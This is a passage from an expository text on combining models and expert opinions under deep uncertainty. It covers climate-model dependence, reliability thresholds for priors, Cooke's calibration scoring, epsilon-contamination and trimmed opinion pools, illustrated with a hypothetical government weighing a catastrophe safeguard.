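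Both exceptions require judgement. NorESM2 and CESM2 are closely related but have very different climate sensitivities. A rule based on institutions keeps both, while a strict rule based on shared atmospheric code might keep only one. For maxmin, keeping both is safer because dropping either could remove the worst case.

Users can also select the subset of models whose average best fits observations. Abramowitz and colleagues report that Herger and others did this in 2018 and got different subsets for different variables and datasets, even for surface temperature. Choosing models by performance alone could give a worse average than choosing them at random, because the best performers may share errors. When the researchers tested the subsets on simulated futures, those that matched the average climate of 1956–2013 also did well there, but those that matched the temperature trend did not.

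Discarding a model has another drawback, which Annan and Hargreaves point out. If we keep the first of two sibling models to arrive and drop the second, the result depends on their order of arrival. Splitting the weight between the two models avoids this.

### When the correction does harm

Two models may produce similar output because both are right. In Annan and Hargreaves's analysis, a French model and one from the American laboratory GFDL had unusually similar temperature maps but no obvious connection. Annan and Hargreaves would not reduce the weight of either, because the similarity may reflect a real constraint on the climate. They judge dependence from what a researcher would expect before seeing the outputs, whereas the weights in the CMIP6 study are calculated from the outputs.

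Abramowitz and colleagues similarly argue that models should agree on processes that observations determine well. Two models don't share an error just because both solve the same well-established equations of fluid motion. Independence matters where the evidence leaves modellers a choice, such as how to represent clouds. But the distance between two models' outputs combines the effects of both kinds of process.

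Some methods do the opposite and reward agreement. The reliability ensemble average, introduced by Giorgi and Mearns, gives more weight to models that match observations and to models that agree with the rest of the ensemble. Submitting many versions of a model can therefore raise the weight given to its whole family. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (Huang, Hammerling and colleagues, 2020) reports that such schemes often did worse than equal weights in practice. Sansom and colleagues cite a more general finding by Weigel and others (2010) that weights that misjudge the models' skill can make projections less reliable than equal weights.

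Testing the weights on stand-ins for the real climate, as in the CMIP6 study, catches some bad ones. But the stand-ins are themselves climate models and share errors with the models being tested. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore treat a good result on such a test as necessary but not sufficient.

Even a careful correction may be small compared with the remaining uncertainty. Huang and colleagues estimated the dependence between CMIP5 models as part of a larger statistical model. For 2070–2100, their average projected temperature was about 0.8°C below the simple average for central North America and 0.5°C above it for East Asia, but their 90% intervals were 3–6°C wide. Those intervals don't allow for errors common to all the models, because they set Sansom and colleagues' factor for such errors, κ, to 1.

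A newer approach measures uncertainty from past prediction errors instead of the spread of the models. Harris and Sriver (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Climate Projections with Conformal Ensembles*, train a statistical model to predict the observed climate from an ensemble of climate models. They hold back some past months, typically 200, and use the size of the errors in those months to set the range around future projections. A shared error that affected the past widens this range, even if all the climate models agree. In tests where climate models stood in for reality, the method described uncertainty better than the spread between models did. But it assumes that the relationship between the models and the real climate stays much the same, so it would miss a shared error that appears only in a warmer world. It also needs a long record of outcomes, which camps forecasting an unprecedented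 catastrophe don't have.

### Checking camps of experts

Expert camps rarely have code to compare or a record of errors to correlate, so the government has to ask how each camp reached its figures. Broomell and Budescu cite earlier researchers who attributed agreement among experts to common data, similar training and methods, published reports and open discussion.

To check for shared data, the government can ask each expert which few pieces of evidence, if false, would change their figure most. It should then trace each piece to its origin, because two reports may depend on the same survey. Even evidence from different origins may not make experts independent. In Broomell and Budescu's model, two experts who each rely on a single, different piece of information still have correlated opinions if those two pieces are correlated.

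When experts have overlapping data, combining the data is better than adjusting the experts' weights. Suppose two experts each estimate an accident rate from 100 incidents, and 50 of the incidents are the same. The average of their estimates is as precise as one based on 133 separate incidents, while an estimate from the combined data uses all 150 distinct incidents. *Combining Overlapping Information* finds that this kind of dependence can have surprising effects on the decision maker's final distribution.

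Questions about experts' training should cover their supervisors, employers, co-authors and methods. A shared method is a concern mainly where the evidence would also have allowed a different one. The government should also record when each expert first saw the others' figures. In a Delphi exercise, the first-round answers are the best guide to what each expert thought independently.

The government can adapt Annan and Hargreaves's test to turn these answers into weights. Someone who knows the field predicts an institute's figure from the spread of all the figures, with names removed. They then learn the figure of a possible near-duplicate and revise their prediction. The fraction of the way they move towards that figure is a rough estimate of α.

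The government only needs to know whether α exceeds about 0.37. Above that value, the average is over 5% when A and B are each split into two institutes and each of the four gets a weight of 1 / (1 + α). At 0.4, the value for climate models from the same institution, the average is 5.06%, so the government narrowly adopts the safeguard. If the interviews suggest that the paired institutes are close to exact copies, it can adopt the safeguard with more confidence.

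No set of weights corrects an error that every camp shares. To look for such errors, the government can add the evidence all the camps rely on, such as the register of near misses, to its record of shared assumptions and test it in the same way. If the test changes the decision, the government should look for an expert who does not use that evidence, even one with a somewhat weaker track record.

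## Setting an evidence threshold for entry

Plain maxmin doesn't weight the priors in the set, so a camp is either in or out. For the quality of a camp's evidence to matter, the decision maker needs an entry threshold, a minimum level of evidence or performance for including a candidate.

### Ranking priors by reliability

In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a procedure for decisions in which some probabilities rest on much better evidence than others. Weirich, in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, describes the steps:

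1. List every probability distribution that the available information does not rule out.
2. Rank the distributions by reliability, which depends on the evidence for each. Careful statistical testing makes a distribution reliable, and guesswork makes it unreliable.
3. Drop those whose reliability is below a threshold.
4. Apply maxmin to the rest.

The threshold depends on how much "epistemic risk", the risk of excluding the correct distribution, the decision maker will accept. Someone who accepts more risk sets a higher threshold and drops more distributions. If only one is left, the procedure becomes ordinary expected utility theory. Someone with no relevant information keeps every distribution and judges each option by its worst outcome.

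Weirich separates epistemic risk from the risk of a bad outcome. The procedure lets the decision maker choose how much epistemic risk to accept, but it fixes the attitude to the risk of a bad outcome because it always ends with maxmin. Accepting more epistemic risk doesn't consistently make the decision bolder or more cautious. Suppose that, in the safeguard example, camp E has the weakest evidence and camp D the next weakest. A threshold that removes only E changes the decision from rejecting the safeguard to adopting it, and a higher threshold that also removes D changes it back.

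### Whether a prior can be wrong

Ranking priors by reliability assumes that one of them is correct. Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, denies this for degrees of belief. Levi takes up a character from Gärdenfors and Sahlin's paper, Miss Julie, who has to bet on a tennis match. Suppose she is undecided between a probability of 90% and one of 10% that player 1 will win, and treats these as rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. She should then give each hypothesis a probability. If she gives the first x, her overall probability that player 1 wins is

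0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)

If x is one half, this comes to 50%, which she had already ruled out. The result is 90% or 10% only if x is 1 or 0, and in either case she is no longer undecided.

Levi concludes that a distribution used to calculate expected utilities can be permissible or impermissible but not true or false, so nobody takes an epistemic risk by dropping one. Claims about objective chances, however, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, can be true or false, so a person can be wrong to reject them. Levi accuses Gärdenfors and Sahlin of confusing the two kinds of probability. Weirich interprets them as meaning objective probabilities, in which case the ranking makes sense.

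The dispute affects which candidates a government can sensibly test. A hurricane model predicts a frequency that a long enough record could refute. Camp D's 20% probability for a catastrophe that can happen only once is harder to treat as a claim about chance. But D presumably has an account of how the catastrophe would happen, and that account can be wrong. The government can apply its threshold to the evidence for that account rather than to the 20%.

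Levi also objects to the last step of the procedure. Suppose Miss Julie knows nothing about the players and can take one of two bets or decline both.

| Option | Player 1 wins | Player 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +55 | −45 |
| Second bet | −46 | +54 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

Under maxmin, she should decline both bets. But declining is never the best option, because the first bet has a positive expected value whenever player 1's chance of winning is above 45%, and the second whenever it is below 54%. Levi's rule therefore keeps only the options that are best under at least one permissible distribution, then chooses the one with the best worst case, which here is the first bet.

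Gärdenfors and Sahlin objected that Levi's rule makes choices depend on irrelevant options. Under the rule, Miss Julie should decline the first bet if it is the only one available, but take it if the second bet is also offered. Levi accepts this result, arguing that an option can pass all the tests without being better than the others.

Under Levi's rule, the government still has to decide which camps belong in the set. With camps A, B and C, going without the safeguard is best under every camp, so the government rejects it. With D included, each option is best under some camp, so the government chooses by comparing worst cases. Levi regards the choice of what to count as the worst case as a value judgement, and it can change the decision. With all five camps, comparing the worst expected losses favours rejection, but comparing the worst outcomes favours adoption, because the worst loss is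 100 without the safeguard and 45 with it (E's cost of 25 plus the reduced damage of 20).

### Counting unreliability as a cost

Weirich would do without the reliability threshold. Under a rule that I. J. Good proposed in 1952, an option is rational if it maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Weirich lets the unreliability of the probabilities affect the outcomes, so someone who dislikes relying on weak evidence counts that reliance as part of the option's outcome. In Ellsberg's experiment, such a person values every outcome of a bet on the unknown urn slightly less than the same outcome of a bet on the known one.

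This leaves the attitude to risk open, whereas maxmin requires caution. Weirich admits that outcomes defined this broadly are hard to evaluate, but thinks sound foundations are worth the effort.

Admitting another camp has a smaller effect under Good's rule. With A, B and C, only rejecting the safeguard is rational. Adding D makes adopting it rational too, but doesn't require it, which may not help a ministry that wants an answer. Penalizing reliance on disputed probabilities can have the same effect as adding D. If the government counts that reliance as an extra loss of 2 when it goes without the safeguard, and 0 when it adopts it, camp C's losses become 5 without the safeguard and 4.6 with it. Adopting the safeguard is then rational even without D. The evidence doesn't determine whether the extra loss should be 2 or 0.2.

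### Occam's window

Where each candidate has a probability, the threshold can be a ratio. Madigan and Raftery (1991), in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models using Occam's Window*, which appeared in a journal in 1994, start with a list of models, a starting probability for each, and a body of data. They update the probabilities by Bayes' theorem and keep model k only if

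(probability of the leading model) / (probability of model k) ≤ C

They then drop any remaining model that contains a simpler one with a higher probability. They set C to 20 in their examples, by analogy with the 5% cutoff for p-values. They also mention suggested values of 10 to 100 for general use and 1,000 for forensic evidence in criminal cases.

The window makes some calculations possible. With only ten variables, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ models of one type that Madigan and Raftery study, far too many to average. They also defend the window on principle, arguing that because scientists discard models that predict far worse than the best one, such models are no longer part of the real uncertainty.

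They concede that the discarded models may together hold much of the probability, even if each holds very little. In one example they cite, it took hundreds of the 4,096 models to account for 90% of the probability. In 1991 they called their method an exact solution based on how science works, but Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997), in *Bayesian model averaging for linear regression models*, called it "ad hoc".

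Suppose the government applies a window with C = 20 to camps A to D, using the second-order weights as probabilities. A camp then stays in the set only if the leading weight is at most 20 times its own. If D has 5% and the other three have about 31.7% each, the leading weight is 6.3 times D's, so D stays and maxmin favours the safeguard. If D has 1% and the others have 33% each, the ratio is 33, so D is dropped and maxmin favours going without the safeguard.

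| C | Weight below which D leaves | Maxmin choice if D has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | Reject |
| 20 | 1.6% | Reject |
| 100 | 0.33% | Adopt |
| 1,000 | 0.033% | Adopt |

The standard borrowed from p-values and the one for criminal evidence therefore lead to opposite policies. How the government groups the other camps also matters, because regrouping them can remove D even if nobody changes their mind. If D has 4% and A, B and C have 32% each, the ratio is 8 and D stays. If the government treats A, B and C as a single camp with 96%, the ratio is 24 and D leaves.

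Dropping D can also change the decision in the smooth ambiguity model. If D has a weight of 1%, dropping it reverses the decision at θ = 0.5 but not at θ = 0.2, where D would need a weight of 2%.

A cutoff can keep a nearly discredited model from controlling policy, as one did in Cogley and Sargent's simulated bank. But the window is based only on probabilities, so it ignores how much the decision would suffer if a dropped model were right. Gelman (2016) reproduces a criticism of Raftery's related work that also applies here, that it is impossible to select a model adequate for specific purposes without considering those purposes. A window suitable for choosing a forecast may be too narrow for deciding whether to guard against a catastrophe.

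### A likelihood-ratio test

The government can also test priors without giving them starting weights. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, think the Bayesian model makes people implausibly ambitious about what they can learn in complicated environments. Their decision maker begins with a set of priors and uses the data to remove the ones that fit poorly. A prior stays if

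(probability it gave to the data) ≥ α × (highest probability that any prior gave to the data)

where α is between 0 and 1. The decision maker updates the remaining priors by Bayes' theorem and applies maxmin to the results. If α is close to 0, almost everything stays. If α is 1, only the best-fitting prior does.

Suppose the camps' figures are annual probabilities and no catastrophe has happened for n years. Camp A's figure gives this record a probability of 0.999ⁿ, the highest of the four, and D's gives it 0.8ⁿ. With α at 0.05, D passes after 13 years, when its ratio to A is 0.056. After 14 years the ratio is 0.045 and D fails, so the government stops favouring the safeguard. C would fail after 102 years without a catastrophe and B after 332.

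If all the starting weights are equal, this test keeps the same members as an Occam's window with C at 20 and without its rule about simpler models. If the weights are unequal, the results can differ because the likelihood-ratio test doesn't use them. The decision maker runs the test on the whole record each time, so a prior that fails can return later. D would pass again if the catastrophe struck in the fifteenth year, but that would be too late to help the decision maker prepare for it.

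In Epstein and Schneider's model, ambiguity disappears as evidence accumulates if all the data come from one unchanging urn, and the decision maker eventually learns the truth. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* offers an alternative, motivated by reports that people's violations of Bayesian choice theory persist. Its model also admits only priors that pass a plausibility test against the data, but some ambiguity can remain however much data arrive. For a government, shrinking the set of priors over time makes sense only if the future resembles the conditions that produced the data.

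### Detection-error probabilities

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a threshold for models that nobody has listed. Cogley and Sargent explain that this approach starts from one specified model and surrounds it with an uncountable set of vaguely specified alternatives, limited by their entropy relative to that model. The decision maker can't put a unique prior over so many alternatives and therefore uses a minimax rule.

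Hansen and Sargent decide how far the cloud should extend by asking how easily a statistician could distinguish an alternative from the central model. Imagine that one of the two models has generated a record as long as the real one, and that the statistician picks whichever makes this record more probable. The detection-error probability is

½ × (chance of picking the alternative when the central model is right) + ½ × (chance of picking the central model when the alternative is right)

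The detection-error probability is the chance that a statistical test on a record of a given length picks the wrong one of two models. It is 50% when the two models make identical predictions and close to zero when a record of that length would almost always tell them apart. Alternatives with a detection-error probability above some cutoff go into the set.

Suppose camp B is the central model, the record covers ten years, and the camps' figures are again annual probabilities. If the record contains no catastrophe, it favours the camp with the lower figure. Otherwise, it favours the camp with the higher figure.

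| Alternative to B | Chance of error if B is right | Chance of error if the alternative is right | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 46% |
| C | 10% | 74% | 42% |
| D | 10% | 11% | 10.1% |

The government adopts the safeguard if the cutoff is 10%, which D just meets, but rejects it if the cutoff is 20%, which excludes D. The calculation depends on the length of the record, not on what happened during it. With 20 years of data, D's figure falls to about 4%, so D would miss the 10% cutoff even if the actual record favoured D over B.

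### Testing experts with calibration questions

Experts seldom give predictions for a long series of past data. Roger Cooke's classical model instead tests them with questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will know them soon after the interviews, but the experts do not. In one exercise for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, while their central estimates averaged 533.

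Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains the scoring. In a version with three percentiles, it works as follows:

1. For each of about ten questions, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
2. The analyst finds the share of true values that actually fell in each interval, and calculates 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the actual share in interval i and pᵢ is the expected one.
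3. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It comes from a chi-square distribution, here with three degrees of freedom.
4. A separate information score rewards experts whose distributions are more concentrated.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to accuracy × information if the accuracy score reaches a cutoff, and is zero otherwise.

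An expert whose four intervals contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of ten true values gets an accuracy score of 0.68, while an overconfident expert with counts of 2, 3, 2 and 3 gets 0.014. A cutoff of 0.01 admits both experts, and a cutoff of 0.05 admits only the first. If the two are equally informative, admitting the overconfident expert hardly affects a weighted average, because that expert gets only 2% of the weight, but under maxmin it could determine the decision.

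In Cooke's theory, the cutoff means that experts can maximise their expected long-run weight only by stating their true beliefs. But the theory doesn't determine the cutoff's value. Analysts sometimes choose the value that gives the combined forecast the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. They may also use 0.05 or 0.01, or set the cutoff so low that every expert gets some weight. Cooke stresses that experts with no weight are not rejected, because their reasoning still appears in the results, but maxmin doesn't allow this kind of partial membership.

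*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts, about three quarters of whom would fail at the 5% level. A government that used this cutoff to build a set of priors would lose most of its panel.

There is good evidence for using Cooke's weights to average experts' forecasts, but it doesn't show that a maxmin set is safer without the low scorers. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted forecasts had a higher combined score than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies, which would have a probability of about two in ten million if the methods were equally good. The advantage came from narrower distributions. Average accuracy on the test questions was lower with Cooke's weights, at 0.43 against 0.54, though a perfectly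 calibrated forecaster would average only 0.5.

Critics have worried that differences between experts might reflect fatigue, distraction or the particular questions asked. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the differences were noise, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. They did not, although the researchers estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. The test covers only the calibration questions, so it can't establish that an expert who did well on them will do well on the question the government cares about.

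Which experts enter can also depend on which test questions are used. Cooke says that ten questions reveal only large differences in accuracy. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

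### How the choice of score decides who passes

Cooke describes two forecasters who use the same probabilities of rain on the same number of days. One is perfectly calibrated, yet the other, who is wildly inaccurate, gets the higher quadratic score, a common measure of forecasting skill. In a simpler example of this, both forecasters announce a 60% chance of rain on 500 days and a 40% chance on another 500. For the first, it rains on 300 of the 60% days and 200 of the 40% days, exactly as announced. For the second, it rains on all of the 60% days and none of the 40% days.

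The quadratic score is 2r − r² − (1 − r)², where r is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is 0.68 when r is 0.6 and 0.28 when r is 0.4. The first forecaster averages 0.52 and the second 0.68. Only the second forecaster meets a minimum quadratic score of 0.6, while only the first passes Cooke's accuracy test.

Cooke warns against basing decisions on such inaccurate forecasts. In the simpler example, someone who knew the second forecaster's habit could predict rain perfectly, so the warning applies to people who use the figures as stated. Maxmin uses the figures as stated, so calibration is the better entry test for a set of priors, unless the government can recalibrate the forecasts first.

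Some scores also don't account for which errors are dangerous. Cooke analyses the continuous ranked probability score, which researchers have used for COVID-19 forecasts. Suppose the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with high values meaning disaster. One expert spreads the forecast evenly from 0 to 0.7 and another from 0.3 to 1. Their expected scores are identical, but the first has ruled out the worst 30% of outcomes and the second the mildest 30%. If both just pass the threshold, the government can't tell from the score which of them it can safely rely on.

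### Climate models that warm too much

Climate scientists have had to decide what to do with models that fail a test after joining the ensemble. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), by scientists who proposed an answer in *Nature*, reports that about a fifth of the CMIP6 models lay outside the 90% range for climate sensitivity in the sixth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A major 2020 review had put that range at 2.2–4.9°C, and 18% of the models had a sensitivity above 5°C. Studies found that the very sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and the ones tested on the last ice age also had trouble simulating it.

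Earlier assessments had mostly treated the models as equally valid. For the sixth, the panel combined the results of three studies, which weighted models by their fit to past temperatures, with those of a simple climate model tuned to the best estimate of sensitivity. This lowered projected warming in 2100 by 0.2–0.7°C compared with the models' unweighted average, depending on the emissions scenario. But the panel published these adjusted projections only for global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying rainfall, daily extremes or particular regions still had to use the original models.

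Zeke Hausfather and colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2022 that researchers keep only climate models whose transient climate response, a measure of warming while carbon dioxide is still rising, is within the IPCC's "likely" range of 1.4–2.2°C. The average of these models closely matches the IPCC's adjusted projections. Screening by the likely range for climate sensitivity, 2.5–4°C, gives similar results but removes 60% of the models instead of 40%.

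A likely range is a 66% range, so the true value has roughly a one in three chance of lying outside it, which is a high risk of error for a maxmin set. Hausfather and colleagues intend the screen for estimating likely outcomes, and it is suitable for that. For low-probability, high-impact risks, they recommend using the very sensitive models, because the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C is still more than 5%. A model that fails the screen can therefore still be essential for another purpose, as Gelman's objection implies.

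Screening on sensitivity also discards useful information. Future drought in the North American southwest, for example, is uncertain for reasons largely unrelated to sensitivity. Hausfather and colleagues therefore suggest comparing all the models at the same level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each one reaches it. This keeps every model in the set, but researchers still need a separate estimate of when the world will reach that level.

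The problem soon appeared in studies of climate impacts. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* cites a projected mass extinction in the oceans, based on warming of about 18°C by 2300. Lange (2022), in *Too Hot To Be True*, told impact modellers that CMIP6 produces earlier and larger impacts than CMIP5 because its models warm faster. The modellers' project used only five climate models, so a screen that removed 40% of them would leave three.

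Later observations support screening models before averaging them. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, by one of the scientists behind the 2022 proposal, finds that the average CMIP6 model has warmed about 25% faster than the real world over 55 years. This is evidence against the unscreened average, but it can't rule out every high-sensitivity model.

### When the past is a poor guide

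The quiet years in the likelihood-ratio test counted against D because D's 20% applied to each of them. If D instead expected the danger to begin only when a new technology spreads in the next decade, it would predict those quiet years as confidently as A does, and the record wouldn't favor either. A camp can also pass every test on past data and still be wrong about conditions that have never occurred.

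Cooke's method has the same limit, because the quantities that matter are rarely observed soon enough to score experts' estimates of them. Researchers therefore validate the method on calibration questions. For climate models, the last ice age offers a partial remedy, because it tests them in a climate very different from today's. A government could also look for evidence from unusual conditions, such as near misses or accidents in related technologies.

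The government could also ask each camp what its account implies about the next few years, and agree with the camps in advance on the score and the cutoff. D might expect a certain kind of incident to become more common, while A expects no change. If the incidents don't increase, the government has a reason to exclude D that D has already accepted. If A and D predict the same things until the catastrophe happens, no performance threshold can separate them, and the government has to judge the evidence for their accounts directly.

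## Limiting the influence of outliers

If no test can separate camp D from the others, D stays in the set, and under maxmin its 20% alone determines how the government rates going without the safeguard. The government can keep such a camp and still limit its influence by mixing D's view into a central prior at a fixed share, capping the weight on any group of camps, or setting aside the most extreme figures.

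### Epsilon-contamination

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber asked how to estimate an average when a few of the data may be gross errors. In his model, most observations, a share 1 − ε, come from a normal distribution, and the remaining share, ε, come from an unknown one. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definition of a model that is only approximately valid.

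Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, applied the idea to priors instead of data. They start from a prior that someone has stated and allow for some error in it. The resulting set is

C = { (1 − ε)p₀ + εq : q in Q }

where p₀ is the central prior, ε is the amount of error that seems possible, and Q is the class of priors that may contaminate it. Berger and Berliner consider several classes. One contains every distribution. Another contains only symmetric distributions with a single peak, which rules out a contaminating prior that puts all its probability on some odd state far from the centre.

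Since expected utility under a mixture is the same mixture of the expected utilities, only the contaminating part depends on q. The maxmin value of an option is therefore

V(a) = (1 − ε) × (expected utility of a under p₀) + ε × (lowest expected utility of a in Q)

If Q contains every distribution, the worst one puts all its probability on the state where the option does worst, so the last term is ε times the utility of the option's worst outcome.

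Nishimura and Ozaki derive this version from axioms about preferences in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination* (2002, published in a journal in 2006). Their decision maker is almost convinced of one distribution but fears there is a chance ε that it is completely wrong, in which case she knows nothing about the true distribution. Under one of their two new axioms, no option is better than a gamble that gives the option's best outcome with probability 1 − ε and its worst with probability ε. Going without the safeguard leads to a loss of either 0 or 100, so if ε is 10%, the government can't rate it better than a sure loss of 10, however unlikely the catastrophe seems.

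Given these axioms, every option is equivalent to a gamble that yields the option's worst outcome with probability ε and some sure outcome otherwise. The other new axiom requires the sure outcomes to follow ordinary expected utility theory, whatever the worst outcomes are. When ε is zero, the axioms reduce to those of ordinary expected utility.

The idea predates the axioms. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) observed that many people facing ambiguity act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect the worst. In the contamination model, ε sets the size of this shift.

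### What the government still has to choose

Suppose the government takes the average of camps A, B and C, 1.37%, as its central prior. Under that prior, the expected loss is 1.37 without the safeguard and 4.27 with it. If D is the only contaminant, the safeguard has the lower expected loss once ε passes about 19.5%, because the probability of catastrophe then exceeds 5%. The threshold for D's weight in a plain average is the same, because with one central prior and one contaminant the rule is a weighted average.

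The rule behaves differently once Q has several members, because each option can then have its own worst case.

| What may contaminate the centre | Share ε above which the safeguard wins |
|---|---|
| Camp D only | 19.5% |
| Any probability of catastrophe up to 50% | 7.5% |
| Any probability of catastrophe | 3.7% |
| Any probability, and any safeguard cost up to 25 | 5.0% |
| Camps D and E | Never |
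| Any probability, and any safeguard cost up to 90 | Never |

When D and E can both contaminate the centre, the safeguard does worse than the alternative both at the centre and, as under plain maxmin, in the worst case, so no value of ε makes it the preferred option.

The choice of centre also matters. If the contamination can take any probability, the threshold for ε is 4.9% with A's figure at the centre and 2.1% with C's. If the government had used the average of all four camps, 6.0%, as the centre, the safeguard would be favoured without any contamination. Any ε above 5% favours the safeguard even if the central prior gives the catastrophe zero probability, because the contamination alone raises the worst-case probability above 5%.

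The government no longer has to decide whether to include D, but it has to choose ε, the centre and the class. It can at least use evidence to choose ε, which represents the chance that the central view is badly wrong, by looking at how often a similar consensus failed in the past. But 100 comparable cases would be too few to reliably distinguish an ε of 3% from one of 5%. The two values imply about three and five failures, and either number could easily occur by luck. Yet they give opposite decisions in the third row of the table.

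### A limit on distance from equal weights

Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree*, start from the average that weights all experts equally and limit how far the weights may move from it. A list of weights w₁ to w_N is allowed if

√( Σₙ (wₙ − 1/N)² ) ≤ b

where N is the number of experts. If b is zero, only equal weights are allowed. If b is √((N − 1)/N), any weights are, including all the weight on one expert. This is a particular choice of Λ, the set of weightings that Crès and colleagues leave open.

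The limit also caps the total weight on any group. For k of the N experts, the cap is

k/N + b × √( k(N − k)/N )

or 1 if that is smaller. Athanassoglou and Bosetti recommend such a cap as a check on any one group and a guard against outlier opinions. They then find the lowest and highest expected utility that the allowed weights can produce for each option, and value the option at α times the lowest plus 1 − α times the highest. An α of 1 gives maxmin.

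The method was tried on European Union research into solar power. In a survey in 2010 and 2011, 16 experts estimated what solar electricity would cost in 2030 if research spending stayed the same, rose by 50% or doubled. Two gave answers that broke the laws of probability and were excluded, leaving 14. An economic model then converted each possible cost into a benefit. The benefit was zero if solar power cost more than 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $29 billion at 6 cents and $112 billion at 4 cents. The payoffs below are in billions of dollars, net of research costs.

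| Research spending | Expected payoff, equal weights | Lowest, any weights | Highest, any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.4 | −3.7 | 22.7 |
| Up 50% | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | about 20 | −7.4 | 70.9 |

The lowest figure in each row is a loss of nearly the full cost of the research, because at every level of spending at least one expert saw almost no chance that solar power would become cheap enough to bring any benefit. Plain maxmin over the 14 experts would therefore leave spending unchanged, since that loses the least when the research fails.

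When b is 0.25, the limit allows one expert at most 31% of the weight and three experts together at most 60%. With the limit in place, doubling the budget is best for nearly every combination of b and α. Unchanged spending is best only when both are very high, and the 50% increase is never best.

Three of the 14 experts disagreed completely with the rest. When Athanassoglou and Bosetti ran the analysis on those three alone, the 50% increase was usually the best choice and doubling never was. Giving those three all the weight requires a b of at least 0.51, so whoever sets b decides whether this minority can determine the budget. Athanassoglou and Bosetti don't think b has one correct value, and they suggest trying a reasonable range. They add that people who reject ambiguity aversion can treat the exercise as a sensitivity test. If a small b changes the decision, the experts' weights deserve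 more thought.

In the safeguard example, the cap does not stop camp D from determining the decision. With camps A to D, D has 25% of the weight even when b is zero, which is more than the 19.5% it needs. The cap is more useful in a large panel. If nine experts put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and one puts it at 20%, the average is 2.9% and the government rejects the safeguard. Under maxmin, the lone expert can reverse this decision only if the rules allow that expert about 21% of the weight, which requires b to be about 0.12.

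### Trimming

Trimming removes the most extreme members and uses the rest as usual. It is best supported in forecasting, where averages of many distributions tend to be too wide. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) explain that disagreement between models widens an equally weighted pool, because the pool's variance is the average of the models' own variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose four models have mean forecasts of 100, 110, 120 and 130 cases of a disease, each with a standard deviation of 10. Their pool has a standard deviation of 15. Adding a fifth model with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 30 raises it to 21.

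Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, propose two remedies for badly calibrated pools. Exterior trimming discards the forecasts with the lowest and highest means, or the lowest and highest cumulative probabilities. This makes the pool narrower, which suits a diverse group whose pool is underconfident. Interior trimming discards the middle forecasts and makes the pool wider, which suits forecasters who are overconfident and similar to one another. In surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and Europe, trimmed pools could outperform the untrimmed pool.

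To trim cumulative probabilities, the analyst takes every model's probability of a given number of cases or fewer, drops the highest and the lowest, and averages the rest. The analyst repeats this at each number of cases, so a model can be dropped at one number and kept at another. In the example with five models, the fifth is dropped at 130 cases but kept at 100, where its probability is neither the highest nor the lowest. For a single event such as the catastrophe, each camp has only one probability, so the analyst drops the camps with the highest and lowest.

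The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined projections from several research teams, adopted exterior trimming in its fourth round. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared the hub's projections with what happened in the weeks when events stayed closest to the scenarios' assumptions. Across 14 rounds and three outcomes (cases, hospitalisations and deaths), the trimmed pool ranked first against the individual models in 19 of 42 rankings and in the top three in 39. It also did better than the untrimmed pool and a combination based on medians.

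The trimmed pool was still too narrow. Its 95% intervals contained the true number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the typical single model. It was also weakest when the epidemic was growing: its median projection identified 24% of the increases, 44% of the decreases and 57% of the flat periods. The 95th percentile identified 46% of the increases, though it was worse in flat periods. Someone preparing for a surge therefore needed the upper part of the distribution more than its centre, but these results don't prove that trimming caused the misses.

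*Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* (2017), a theoretical paper by the three researchers who proposed trimming, supports moderate trimming. When forecasters are overconfident and have fitted their models too closely to past data, the average forecast's intervals contain the truth too often and the median forecast's intervals too seldom. A trimmed average falls between them.

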